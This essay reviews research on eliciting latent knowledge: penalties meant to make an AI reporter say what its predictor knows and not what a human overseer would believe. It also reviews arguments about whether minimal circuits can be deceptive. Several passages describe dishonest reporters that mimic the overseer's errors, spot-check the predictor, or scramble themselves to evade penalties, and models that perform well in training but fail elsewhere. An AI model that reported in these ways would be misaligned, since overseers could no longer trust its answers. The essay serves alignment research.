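For each history, the simulator tests which sequences of familiar objects could have produced the overseer's cell counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the overseer's picture gets coarser as the objects get larger. The time needed to test a sequence against that picture then grows more slowly than the number of cells, so translation is slower than simulation once there are enough cells.

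They also assume that extracting the counts takes little computation. The predictor has to compute the counts to predict them, and the simulator can reuse that work, just as the translator reuses the rest of the predictor's work. The assumption would be a poor one if the simulator had to do the adding itself, because a single count can summarize trillions of cells.

The analysis describes how the amount of computation grows, but not how large it is to begin with. The number of object sequences doesn't depend on how many cells each object contains, but it can be enormous. Ten objects that could each be in any of 1,000 places have 10^30 possible arrangements at a single moment. A simulator that tested them all would be slower than the translator until the patterns had at least 10^30 cells. Better inference methods would make the simulator faster than the translator at smaller pattern sizes,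 so the result depends on how hard the simulator's inference is.

### A simulator that has to search

The simulator would need a fixed amount of computation if it copied the way a person thinks, since a person considers only a limited number of possibilities before answering. However, such a copy makes mistakes when the labels come from the person who operated the vault and planned the deception. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees no sign that anyone has used them and decides that the camera is fine.

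To match the operator's labels, the simulator has to make the best inferences it can with the overseer's concepts. That could mean checking all hundred weaknesses, or 161,700 combinations if the operator combined three of them. The predictor faced the same problem, and if it correctly predicted that the video would look normal despite the tampering, it presumably identified the weakness. The translator can use that result without repeating the search, as the simulator must.

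Reusing the predictor's inference can save the translator at most the bits needed to describe the overseer's model and an inference procedure, however large the predictor becomes. The time saved has no such limit, because the same short inference procedure can run for a second or a century, depending on the problem. Larger computers also let the predictor solve harder problems, which gives the translator more work to reuse. The translator's speed advantage might therefore last even though translation becomes slower.

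An exhaustive search over k yes-or-no unknowns takes 2^k steps. In the invented example, that exceeds the translator's 10^11 steps once k reaches 37. If the predictor then grew a thousandfold and translation took 10^14 steps, ten more unknowns would again make the translator faster. This comparison favors the translator, because practical inference methods can often avoid an exhaustive search. But a modest increase in the difficulty of the questions can offset a very large increase in the size of the predictor.

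### Questions that are hard for only one reporter

Christiano and colleagues object that the simulator might be able to solve every inference problem in training exactly. The computation it needs would then again be independent of the predictor's size, and a large enough predictor would make translation slower than simulation. They find it implausible that exact inference is always feasible, because the real world contains exponentially difficult problems. But the simulator may never have to solve those problems. It only needs to answer the training questions, which people chose because they could answer them reliably.

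Asking about an encrypted message may not give the translator an advantage, even if the code is hard to break. Suppose the camera shows such a message and the question is what it says. The simulator can't break the code in any practical amount of time. If the predictor can't either, the translator has nothing to look up, and both reporters fail. If the sender typed the message in full view of the camera, both can answer easily. The translator has an advantage only if the predictor has found the answer and the simulator would need a lot of computation to find it.

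The useful questions therefore fall within a limited range of difficulty. In the invented example, translation saves time only if simulation takes more than 10^11 steps. The predictor must also be able to solve the problem. If it visits each of its 10^13 nodes a hundred times while making a prediction, it can spend 10^15 steps on the problem. It might solve some harder problems if its own concepts offer a quicker method than the overseer's. The four-node vault example is far too easy to fall within this range, and decrypting a well-encrypted message is still far too hard.

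Someone must also know the correct answer, often a person who arranged the situation, like the operator who chose weakness number 9. The answer has to affect what the camera shows too, because otherwise the predictor has little reason to work it out. But anything in the video that depends on the answer gives the simulator a clue, so the clue has to be useful to the predictor and still leave the simulator with a long search.

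For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend cases that demand as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They have no good recipe for producing such cases and would rely on highly skilled labelers to devise them. Checking many answers for consistency might also make the bad reporter's task harder. They consider this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones because they can't rule out a clever dataset that gives translation a large enough advantage. They have not shown how to build one, so a lasting speed advantage for honesty is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

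### Charging for running time

The sample code for the speed penalty measures how long the reporter takes on one question at a time. It starts timing after the predictor has finished, so the penalty covers only the reporter's work.

Since this penalty has no effect on an ordinary network, which does the same amount of work on every input, developers would need a design whose parameters control when it stops. For example, a reporter could work in repeated steps and compute a probability of stopping after each one. If it stops after one step with probability 0.6, after two with probability 0.3 and after three with probability 0.1, its expected running time is

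0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 steps

This design also gives gradient descent a usable gradient, because the expected number of steps can change smoothly with the parameters. A clock reading doesn't show how a small change to each parameter would affect the running time. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice developers would calculate the time from the architecture and the input instead of measuring it, because the calculated value is differentiable.

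A fixed cap on computation would be simpler, but developers would have to set it above what the translator needs and below what the simulator needs, probably without knowing either amount. Penalizing computation time alone also lets a reporter save time by storing a huge table of answers. Christiano and colleagues would train some reporters with penalties on both computation time and complexity, and vary the balance between them. Penalizing circuit size is another way to limit stored information and computation together, and it has let researchers state the problem more formally.

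### Reporters that combine both methods

Even a good set of hard questions might not select the translator. Christiano and colleagues add the condition that translation must be a worthwhile way to save time, and that no other change to the simulator saves more. The invented figures show how demanding this is. Suppose the simulator takes a million steps on 99% of the training questions and about 10^15 on the other 1%, which involve 50 unknowns. It then averages about 10^13 steps per question. The translator takes 10^11 steps on every question, so it is a hundred times faster on average.

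A third reporter could simulate the overseer on the easy questions and translate on the hard ones. Its average would be

0.99 × 10^6 + 0.01 × 10^11 ≈ 10^9 steps

A mixture that uses the overseer's model for easy questions and translates only for the rest is a hundred times faster than translating every time, if the reporter can tell which questions are easy with little computation. The speed penalty would then favor the mixture, but the mixture would be dangerous outside training because a skillfully faked video may look like an easy case. The reporter can quickly explain the clean picture of the diamond using the overseer's model, so it answers "Yes" without consulting the part of the predictor that tracks the theft.

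Christiano and colleagues accept that honesty may not be the fastest policy overall. They would be happy to show that the best reporter at least contains a translator, since they regard finding any task that requires translation as the hardest part of the problem. Developers might then separate the translator from the shortcuts around it using *imitative generalization*, which searches for information that helps people perform a task well. The task here would be answering the training questions under the speed penalty. People, with help from AI systems, would use both the translator and the shortcuts to score well in training, and later use only the translator to get honest answers.

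They think it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make a typical bad reporter use translation in this way. The search also has to produce the translator in a form that people can use, which may take more computation than training a network to use it directly. The proposal makes the speed penalty useful in more cases, but still requires training questions on which translation saves enough time to be worth including.

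Showing that a reporter's answers depend on the predictor's internal state would not be enough to establish that it contains a translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses that state as a random seed (a source of arbitrary numbers) to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the observations, with the probabilities the human simulator would compute. In the first vault example, the overseer assigns a 0.1% chance that the diamond is gone, so this reporter would answer "No" to about one such video in a thousand, whether or not the diamond was there. This method is much simpler and faster than translation wherever simulation is.

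### How size and difficulty affect the ranking

Which way takes less computation depends on the size of the predictor and the difficulty of the questions. The table uses the invented computation figures above, with 20 unknowns for easy inference and 50 for hard inference. The translator visits 1% of the predictor's nodes in every case. The table omits mixed reporters.

When the predictor is large and inference is hard, translating what the AI knows into an answer is about ten thousand times faster than predicting what the overseer believes. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of running time to program length, so this speedup lowers it by only about 13 bits.

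| Predictor | Inference in training | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps | Faster reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10^5 nodes) | Easy | 10^3 | 10^6 | Translator |
| Small (10^5 nodes) | Hard | 10^3 | 10^15 | Translator, if so small a predictor can solve the problem at all |
| Large (10^13 nodes) | Easy | 10^11 | 10^6 | Human simulator |
| Large (10^13 nodes) | Hard | 10^11 | 10^15 | Translator, if the predictor has solved the problem |

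## Does the smallest or fastest circuit for answering questions simulate the questioner?

A penalty on circuit size applies to both length and computation. A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from one or two others. For example, a gate might output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Bits never loop back, so each gate works once per question. The *minimal circuit* for a task is the one with the fewest gates that does the task to a given standard.

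A circuit with few gates has a fairly short description, because it only has to list the gates and their connections. But a short program may need an enormous circuit. A circuit can't loop, so one that opened a lock by trying every combination would need a separate copy of the gates for each combination.

A circuit's *depth*, as distinct from its size, is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long an answer takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive. A table of a million stored answers is only about 20 layers deep, since 20 yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out one entry, but the obvious layout uses about a million gates. A third measure, average running time, applies to programs that can stop early on easy questions, which a circuit cannot do.

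### Would a minimal circuit waste gates on scheming?

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a *daemon*, his term for a circuit that has its own aims and solves the problem only because doing so serves them. For instance, a daemon might predict well because it has worked out that training keeps only good predictors, then predict badly on purpose under other conditions. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for the Solomonoff prior, which ignores running time, but he suspected that selecting purely for efficiency would avoid them.

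His reason was that a daemon does unnecessary work. Suppose a circuit uses a million gates to make predictions and 50,000 more to decide whether predicting well serves its aims, and the decision is "yes" throughout training. Replacing those 50,000 gates with a constant "yes" would give a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions and can never decide otherwise, so the original circuit wasn't minimal.

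This argument is hard to turn into a proof. Christiano had no precise definition of a daemon, and the deliberation may not be in a separate block of gates. In the extreme case, cryptography could scramble the deliberation together with the rest of the circuit, and then no efficient procedure could shrink the circuit. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to find it.

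Wei Dai used human evolution to point out a gap in the intuition. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people don't work out from first principles how to leave the most. They want things like food and friends, which used to lead to the same result with far less thought. The smallest circuit for that task might also have such wants built in, and would keep pursuing them where they no longer help. Christiano agreed. His deletion argument works only against a system that reasons from its own aims to good performance, because only that system has a step to delete.

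Some problems also involve running an agent. If the task is to run whatever program the input describes, the minimal circuit will run a scheming program whenever it is given one. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude such problems, and predicting a person's answers is worryingly similar to them.

### A minimal circuit that learns

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argues that minimal circuits can be deceptive. He uses "deceptive" broadly, for any system that does well in training and then fails in a harmful way elsewhere.

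He starts with tasks that require learning, such as classifying an image using a given set of training examples. He assumes that for some set of these tasks, the minimal circuit contains a learning algorithm that searches for a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) suited to the task and then runs it. He also assumes that on at least one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive policy.

Hubinger then merges all the tasks into one. The merged task begins by picking one of the originals at random, and from then on it has that task's states, actions and rewards, with no way to cross into another. If there are n equally likely tasks, and V_i(C) is the expected reward of circuit C on task i, then

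V_merged(C) = (V_1(C) + … + V_n(C)) / n

A circuit reaches a required score on the merged task exactly when its average score on the original set of tasks reaches the same level. The same circuit is therefore minimal for both, and it contains the learning algorithm that finds a deceptive policy on the bad task. So if the assumptions hold, there is a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

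The proof depends almost entirely on its assumptions. One reader noticed that it uses no property of deception, so any other behavior could take its place, and that it never uses the search either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said the search was there to make the assumptions plausible. A quick search will tend to find policies that are easy to specify, rather than those that take the least computation to run. Hubinger thinks the simplest policies for complex tasks are often powerful optimizers with simple aims, and few simple aims match ours. Selecting for a small outer circuit therefore does nothing to make the policies it finds small or safe. He calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

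Another reader doubted that a minimal circuit would learn anything. The reader argued that people use machine learning because they can't write down the direct solution, which would run faster if they had it. If minimizing the circuit removes deliberation, it should also remove the search and keep only the result. Hubinger answered that stored results take up gates too. Suppose a stored policy takes 10,000 gates per task and a learning algorithm takes ten million for any number of tasks. Learning then takes fewer gates once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The reader accepted that a giant table would lose to a search but still expected a collection of good heuristics to win, and the two did not settle the point.

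Christiano found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked whether selecting for small circuits had contributed to the deception, since the inner search might have caused all of it.

### Simulation without a schemer

Like a calculator, a human simulator doesn't need any aims. It never decides whether to be honest, so it has no part that could be deleted in the way the deletion argument requires.

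The argument does rule out one kind of dishonest reporter, a circuit that works out both the truth and what the overseer believes and then chooses which to report. Such a circuit contains a complete translator and a complete simulator, either of which would fit the training labels on its own. Deleting one of them, along with the gates that make the choice, leaves a smaller circuit that gives the same training answers. But the smallest circuit keeps whichever of the two is smaller, and that could be the simulator.

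We can reuse the earlier invented figures for a large predictor if we count one gate per step and assume that the same gates serve every question. The smallest circuit then simulates the overseer if the training questions are easy and translates if they are hard.

Measuring gate count instead of average running time also removes the advantage of a mixed reporter, which simulates on easy questions and translates on hard ones. Such a program can have a low average running time because it rarely translates, but a circuit must contain the gates for both methods, about 10^11 + 10^6 in this example, so a circuit that only translates is slightly smaller.

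However, the minimal circuit could be a different kind of mixture. Suppose the hard training questions are all about the camera, and translating only the camera concepts takes 10^9 gates. A circuit that translates those concepts and simulates the overseer on everything else needs about a hundredth as many gates as a full translator. It would answer honestly about the camera but repeat the overseer's mistakes about the diamond.

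If the predictor already stores both the truth and the labeler's answer, a reporter of either one needs only a wire to the corresponding bit, so counting gates, like counting bits, favors neither reporter.

### When the predictor trains models of its own

Hubinger's worry about inner search applies to reporters even when nothing in the system has goals. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that itself does some learning. Once it has identified the objects in a scene, it might train a small model to simulate them quickly. That model can contain knowledge that appears nowhere else in the predictor, so the reporter must be able to read it.

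The reporter could train an inner reporter for this purpose, using the same method that favors translation in the outer reporter. It could also just train one to answer as a person would, and either would fit the labels. A speed penalty that works perfectly on the outer reporter might therefore still allow the inner training to produce a simulator.

They suggest that people could ask for a kind of certificate with each answer. If a reporter can be trusted because it is the fastest function that answers many questions well, the certificate would be evidence that the inner reporter is too. They consider this plausible but see many unanswered questions. They are more doubtful that an outer penalty would carry over to the inner training without further effort.

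Christiano made a related suggestion in his response to Hubinger. Suppose a system searches for a forecasting model and uses it to make a long-range forecast that nobody can check. An evaluator can still ask how the system found the model. If a safe search method works about as well as the alternatives, an evaluator who understands why it is safer will trust the resulting forecasts more. Training on the evaluator's ratings then rewards the system for searching safely. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether a preference for speed could be passed down in this way, but he didn't think Hubinger's counterexample was a reason to abandon such preferences.

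### Getting a translator out of a mixture

Removing the translator from a finished mixed circuit could be very difficult, because a small circuit may use the same gates for several purposes. Imitative generalization avoids this problem by learning the useful information separately from the system that uses it.

Ordinary training adjusts a network until the network answers well. Imitative generalization adjusts a body of information, z, until people who use z answer well. The information might be a set of instructions, or a dictionary that connects the predictor's concepts to the overseer's. In a simple form, the search looks for the z that minimizes

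(loss of the answers people give using z) + (penalty for how improbable people judge z to be)

The penalty brings human judgment about what is likely to be true into training. Since z may be too large for anyone to read, AI assistants would help people use it.

The reasoning is clearest when developers know the shortcuts in advance. In the earlier example of a mixed program, developers could keep the shortcut of simulating the overseer on easy questions fixed and search for the best way to answer the hard 1%. The speed penalty favors the translator on those hard questions, because simulation takes 10,000 times as many steps. Developers can then remove the shortcut and use the translator for all questions.

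In practice they won't know the shortcuts, which depend on the predictor, the overseer and the data, so z has to include them too. Christiano and colleagues think imitative generalization could work if it is at least as good as ordinary training at finding ways to score well. Human judgment about what is plausible might even make it better than ordinary training.

The most useful z might also be something nobody understands, such as a huge physics simulation with an instruction to run it. In their wider plan for aligning AI, Christiano and colleagues would use a solution to ELK to make such information intelligible, so a method meant to complete that solution could run into the same problem. For example, if z contains an unreadable function labeled "diamond", people need some way to tell whether it tracks the diamond or what an observer would believe about it.

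The extracted translator might also be incomplete. If every hard training question is about the camera, nothing in the search favors including a definition of "diamond" in z. Removing the shortcut would then leave people with no answer to the question they care about most.

### What a preference for speed costs

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger (2022) is more skeptical than Christiano and colleagues about penalizing computation. Penalizing length as well keeps the computation penalty from selecting a table of memorized answers, but it again puts the translator at a disadvantage because its definitions are long. Hubinger had found many extra penalties that help translation more than simulation, but all of them needed a length penalty to work, so none solves the problem if the translator can be arbitrarily long.

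Measuring circuit size at least means developers don't have to choose how to weigh length against computation, because the number of gates already reflects both. Hubinger sees no clear reason why this weighting should favor translation, and no strong reason why it shouldn't.

One reply to his post proposes a measure based on physics instead, in which gates and wires take up space and signals take time to travel. The volume a signal can reach in time t grows as t³, so looking up one entry in a table of a billion would take about 1,000 units of time, whereas circuit depth counts only about 30 layers. This measure would penalize giant tables without needing a separate penalty for length.

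A strong preference for speed can also make a model perform worse. Hubinger imagines a model that learns how perfect spheres bounce around inside a cube. In training, the spheres collide only with their neighbors. The simplest program checks every pair for a collision, and the fastest program checks only neighbors. With 1,000 spheres that each have ten neighbors, the simplest program makes 499,500 checks and the fastest makes 5,000. The fastest program gives the right answers only until the spheres start to mix.

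A reporter could fail in the same way. If a check for tampering never changes an answer in training, it only adds running time, so a speed penalty favors removing it. The removed check might have caught a new kind of attack. More varied training data would help, as Hubinger says about the spheres, but only if it includes cases where the check changes the answer.

He also points to *double descent*, a pattern in how neural networks perform on new data as they get larger. Performance first improves, then gets worse, and is very poor at about the size where the network can just fit all its training data. Beyond that size it improves again. Developers who selected the smallest network that fits the labels would get one at the worst point on this curve.

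Penalizing depth might avoid the problem, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. One reader added that double descent experiments usually vary width, which hardly changes a network's speed. If so, the evidence counts more against penalizing size than against penalizing depth. Developers would then have to choose between penalizing size, which discourages lookup tables but may hurt generalization, and penalizing depth, which seems safer for performance but does little to discourage them.

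Human brains are some evidence that a preference for speed can coexist with great ability. They have a lot of memory but carry out long chains of steps slowly, so they rely more on stored knowledge than on long calculations. Hubinger cautions that it's unclear how much of their ability depends on this preference rather than on their other features.

He concludes that favoring speed would probably make systems safer, but might reduce their capability so much that developers should look for other ways to make them safe. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of his later arguments, states more definitely that deceptive models use more computation than honest ones, but that selecting for less computation is unlikely to be workable because the resulting models would not perform competitively. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), which grew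 out of long conversations with Hubinger, defends a preference for programs that are both short and fast.

That defense is about systems that scheme, which have to use computation to decide when to deceive and how to avoid getting caught. A human simulator doesn't need that computation. Even if a mixture of speed and simplicity reliably prevented scheming, developers would still need a separate reason to expect it to favor translation.

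*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that many of these arguments lack formal proofs and may not map directly onto neural networks. There is also strong evidence that finding the smallest circuit for a given function is computationally intractable, so training is unlikely to find it for a complex task. One reply to *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that how likely a function is to arise from a network's random starting weights matters more. Gate count and running time don't directly measure that likelihood.

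## Can the bits spent on an honest translation be recovered elsewhere in the model?

Some of the translator's bits repeat information found elsewhere in the model, so they could do what Christiano and colleagues call "double duty" by defining the reporter and also shortening the description of either the people in the world model or the predictor as a whole. If this saves enough bits, translation no longer needs more bits overall than simulation.

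An ordinary preference for short programs might recover the bits spent on honest translation without any special design. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, finds it plausible that a world model that includes people contains enough information about language for a translator to reuse. But if the model represents people as networks of neurons, it may be hard to extract what their words mean. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, biases included, the simplest way to reuse that representation might also copy their mistakes, making the translator a simulator of human answers.

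### Two heads and one world model

Christiano's training scheme is designed to secure the saving. It uses one network with two output parts, called *heads*, that share the network's model of the world. One head translates, and the other predicts what a person would answer. The scheme treats the network's parameters as if they were filled in at random in two stages. The first stage sets both heads and part of the world model, but leaves out how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, and repeats until the heads agree on every training question.

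A condition like this saves bits. Picking one number out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. If the number must also pass a test that only one in 256 passes, four candidates remain, and 2 bits are enough. In general, if a fraction p of the candidates meets a condition, the condition saves log₂(1/p) bits.

Christiano works this out with the sizes from his original comparison: N bits for the world model, 10,000 for the translator and 1,000 for the simulator. Suppose the first stage contains both heads and half of the world model. Without the condition, the total would be N + 11,000 bits, more than for either reporter alone. But very few descriptions of people would have them use words the way the translator does. Christiano supposes that the fraction is 2^(−10,000), the same as the chance of drawing a correct translator at random. The condition then saves 10,000 bits:

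(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is exactly the number of bits that a network that only simulates the overseer would need. Bits are saved only because the two heads differ. If both heads simulated the overseer, they would agree no matter what the second stage contained, so the condition that they agree would rule nothing out.

The sum also assumes that correct language is as rare among descriptions of people as among translators. A short description of the world might produce competent speakers without listing any rules of language, for example by following physics from the big bang until speakers evolve. If a fraction 2^(−4,000) of the descriptions gave correct usage, the condition would save only 4,000 bits, and the total would be N + 7,000. Christiano thinks he could handle such cases by having AI systems help the overseer, but he doesn't give the argument.

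A reader of Hubinger's analysis raised the separate objection that many questions have several honest answers, so a translator that always picked the same one as a person might have to predict the person. Christiano replied that the condition should only require the translator's answers to look plausible to the other head.

### Why the scheme can only level the costs

The second stage can always make the two heads agree by describing a world in which people's answers come from a copy of the translator. That description takes at most about 10,000 bits, so at least a fraction 2^(−10,000) of the possible second stages make the heads agree. Requiring agreement therefore recovers no more bits than the translator used. The simulator's 1,000 bits are still needed, so the two-headed network uses at least as many bits in total as a plain simulator.

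Christiano claims no more than this. To break the tie, he would add a second, more reliable labeling process that catches some of the first one's errors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later showed that correct feedback in training can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly, but only under certain circumstances.

The saving also has a price in computation. A network could store just the first stage and the rule that its heads must agree, but it would then have to search for the second stage every time it answered a question. Christiano moves this search into training. With a for the first stage and b for the second, the two-stage process gives each pair that meets the condition the probability

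P(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) / p(agree | a)

The denominator is the chance that the heads agree when b is random. Calculating it means adding up the probabilities of all the second stages that meet the condition. Training would have to do this again whenever it adjusted a, so every step of the outer optimization would contain an inner one. Christiano was fairly optimistic about avoiding most of this work. The best second stage should change only slowly as the first one changes, so training could alternate small steps on each. Developers already do something similar with generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks that train against each other.

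### Other ways to earn the discount

Hubinger, who worked on the scheme with Christiano, looked for dishonest networks that it would select over honest ones. He found that the network effectively determines the condition, which need not be agreement between the heads. A simulator can also save bits with any other check that takes few bits to describe.

A simulator could, for example, require the world model to be logically consistent. This rules out many world models, so the right one takes fewer bits to specify. An honest network can require both consistency and agreement, but the two conditions may save some of the same bits. Suppose consistency alone rules out many descriptions of people who misuse words, so adding agreement saves only 7,000 more bits. That is 3,000 fewer than the translation takes. Hubinger sketched a remedy that applies many rounds of conditions in sequence, so that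 earlier rounds also shorten the translator's own description. He had not worked out the details, and he warned that it could be extremely difficult to implement.

A more damaging check uses the training data. Because the condition applies only to training inputs, a simulator can be built so that its world model must predict the second half of each training video from the first. This check takes few bits to state, but it might determine most of the world model, including how people talk. Requiring agreement would then save almost no bits. Hubinger considered this problem essentially fatal to the original scheme.

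His remedy was to apply the condition to all possible inputs. To save the same number of bits, a simulator would then have to distinguish real videos from invented ones, which might take about as many bits as the world model itself. The simulator might need fewer bits if the training data included digitally signed documents and the key for verifying them, since it could then apply its check only to signed inputs. This workaround would fail if the program that searches for violations of the condition never saw the training data and so could not produce a valid signature. But Hubinger doubted that developers could train such a program without the data.

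The condition cannot apply to every question, because the heads should disagree when the overseer has been fooled. It must therefore cover only questions that a person should be able to understand and answer correctly. The second stage can then meet the condition by describing a person who understands nothing, a trick that Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". Such a person would not give the answers in the training set, but the discount depends only on how rarely second stages meet the condition. If describing this person takes 50 bits, at least a fraction 2^(−50) of second stages meet it, so the condition saves at most 50 bits and the total is at least N + 10,950.

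Hubinger considered this essentially fatal too, so each version of the condition has a flaw that he couldn't fully fix. He suggested replacing the test of understanding with a set of questions about basic facts, defined without reference to the model of people. He didn't expect such a set to be hard to find, but he didn't specify one.

His other remedies look more promising, though none is complete. The second stage might describe people who never let some complicated event happen. For example, if they always choose not to live for a million years, the network doesn't need to work out what they would say at that age. Christiano had suggested holding the translator's head fixed while training adjusts the rest of the network to make the heads agree, which should remove the reward for simplifying the world. Hubinger's formal version of this idea gives the honest network a twofold advantage,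 which might not be enough for very complicated events. His version also requires a kind of random sampling that is probably impossible with neural networks.

How the network divides its parameters between the stages can also cause trouble. If the penalty is on squared changes, moving a parameter by 2 in one stage adds 4 to the penalty, but moving it by 1 in each stage adds only 2. This favors dividing everything evenly over putting language in the first stage and people in the second. A penalty on the absolute change is 2 either way. Hubinger thought developers could probably get the same effect by letting networks grow during training and penalizing them in proportion to their size.

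### A reporter that fits only one predictor

The translator's bits can also shorten the description of the predictor. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, a translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which makes sense only if those nodes have the meanings the translator relies on. Many small changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. A human simulator reads only the predicted videos, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a *specificity penalty*, which is larger for a reporter that works with many different predictors. A reporter "works" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to the overseer given the predicted videos.

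Nobody can count all those predictors, so the algorithm estimates how hard it is to find one. It scores a predictor by adding its complexity to a measure of how implausible the reporter's answers about its videos look. It then starts from the real predictor and searches for an alternative with the lowest possible score. The reporter's penalty is

(score of the real predictor) − (score of the best alternative) + (complexity of the reporter)

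The reporter's penalty is its own complexity minus the complexity that any predictor would need to work with it.

Some invented numbers show how this can change the ranking. Suppose that the real predictor takes 1,000,000 bits and that all the answers look plausible. The simplest predictor that works with the simulator takes 10,000 bits, and the simplest one that works with the translator takes 100,000. With the earlier lengths of 105,000 bits for the simulator and 150,000 for the translator, the penalties are

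simulator: 1,000,000 − 10,000 + 105,000 = 1,095,000

translator: 1,000,000 − 100,000 + 150,000 = 1,050,000

The translator now has the lower penalty even though it is the longer program.

The algorithm needs some safeguards. A reporter could lower its own penalty by making good alternatives hard to find, so a real version would have to measure how much the reporter helps compress each training step. The best alternative might also be a predictor that is certain nothing interesting ever happens, because almost any reporter gives plausible answers about such a world. That predictor would assign nearly every event far too low a probability, so Christiano and colleagues would exclude it by also checking conditional probabilities.

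Even with these safeguards, a dishonest reporter can deliberately make itself specific to the real predictor. It memorizes what that predictor looks like and, before each answer, compares one randomly chosen part with its memory. It simulates the overseer if the part matches and answers nonsense otherwise. If 1% of the predictor's parts were altered, it would answer nonsense to about 100 of 10,000 questions. Checking a few parts per question could make it more sensitive to changes than the honest translator.

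When the predictor is complicated, memorizing it takes many bits, which protects the translator. In the example, each bit that the simulator memorizes adds one bit to its length and recovers at most one, so it gains nothing. Christiano and colleagues say that the penalty must weigh specificity and complexity equally. If recovered bits counted for more than added length, the simulator could gain by memorizing.

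However, an enormous predictor can still have a short description. A model of low-level physics may have a node for every atom but use the same few laws for all of them. If those laws take 2,000 bits, a simulator that stores them takes about 107,000 bits. The translator can recover at most the 2,000 bits that describe the predictor, so its penalty is at least 150,000 bits.

The bits that a realistic predictor uses to describe people don't give the translator an advantage, since a human simulator saves just as many of them. The predictor might even avoid using those bits by describing simpler starting conditions from which people evolve. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the penalty can solve the problem but don't consider the question completely settled. They see more promise in the case they consider typical, where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor.

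Two entries in the Alignment Research Center's prize competition tried to repair the penalty by extending it to any reporter that developers could easily transform into one that works with many predictors. This catches the simplest version of the spot-checking reporter, since deleting the check leaves an ordinary simulator.

The repair fails if the check cannot be separated from the rest of the program. Cryptographers study indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that people can run it but cannot usefully adapt it. Many researchers think such scrambling is possible, and the Alignment Research Center believes that simpler forms would be enough here. Transforming the scrambled reporter would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. Scrambling makes the program longer and slower, but where simulation is much simpler and faster than translation,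 the scrambled simulator still gets a lower penalty. The repaired penalty can therefore be lower for a dishonest reporter, though this doesn't show that gradient descent would be likely to find one so elaborate.

### Compressing the reporter itself

If the predictor is too simple to compress, the translator is the only place left to save bits. Christiano and colleagues suggest specifying only part of the reporter, then searching for a way to complete it that is consistent with what the overseer already believes. Suppose the predictor models the world in terms of quarks. The partial description might specify only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, leaving the search to find a definition that fits.

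A partial description of the right definition might take fewer bits than the human simulator, which has to specify everything the overseer believes about diamonds. A few facts could be enough to identify the definition. It would then predict the overseer's other beliefs, and successful predictions would be evidence that it is correct. For example, if the full definition takes a million bits but the partial description takes only 1,000, a search finds the rest. The search can also run once in advance, so the reporter doesn't have to repeat it for every question. The approach works best where the specificity penalty fails, because a translation into the terms of a very simple predictor ought to be compressible. Christiano and colleagues think the two methods together might make a predictor with a translator shorter than the same predictor with a simulator.

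Consistency alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful translation. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a test of whether advancing the predictor's grid by a step and then translating it gives the same result as translating it first and then advancing it by the overseer's rules. A translation that turns every grid into an empty one passes the test, because an empty grid stays empty.

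The human simulator is a harder case, because it also gives the right answers in training. "Whatever would make the overseer believe there is a diamond" is also a function of the quarks, and it fits everything the overseer believes about diamonds. Unless the partial description excludes this function, the search may return it instead of the honest definition. So the description must use few bits to specify either a family of functions that contains the translator but not the simulator, or a penalty that separates the two.

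Christiano and colleagues do not know how to do this. They propose learning the family during training instead of designing it by hand. That might be a good way to find a suitable family, but it gives them little reassurance because they are not sure one exists.

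## Can a penalty on which internal variables are read favour the truth?

The predictor works out facts such as the position of the diamond, then predicts the video those facts produce. The direct translator reads the facts, while the human simulator reads the predicted video. Christiano and colleagues therefore find it suspicious if a reporter depends on the predictor's final result, and they suggest penalizing reporters that read late, or *downstream*, variables.

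### Charging for the predictor's work

The reporter chooses which of the predictor's variables to read. For each question q, it pays

cost(q) = (computation the predictor needs to obtain those variables) + (computation the reporter adds)

The ordinary speed penalty includes only the second term. The first term alone would not work either, because a reporter could read just the predictor's inputs and random choices, which take almost no computation to obtain, and then redo all of the predictor's work itself. In their sample code, Christiano and colleagues give the reporter only those inputs and choices, so it has to recompute anything else it needs, and a single penalty on running time covers both terms. A rougher version for an ordinary network attaches a question-answering head to every layer and prefers the heads at earlier layers.

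The penalty works well when evidence of a theft appears late. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Long afterwards the screen rips, and the overseer realizes what happened. To use invented numbers, say the video lasts 100 seconds, the predictor takes 10^9 steps to process each second, the theft happens at second 20 and the screen rips at second 90. The translator can answer "No" once the predictor reaches second 20, after 2 × 10^10 steps. The simulator's answer depends on whether the overseer will ever see a clue, so it needs the whole video, which takes 10^11 steps. Even if the simulator's own inference takes almost no computation, the translator uses less in total as long as its lookup takes fewer than the 8 × 10^10 steps it saves.

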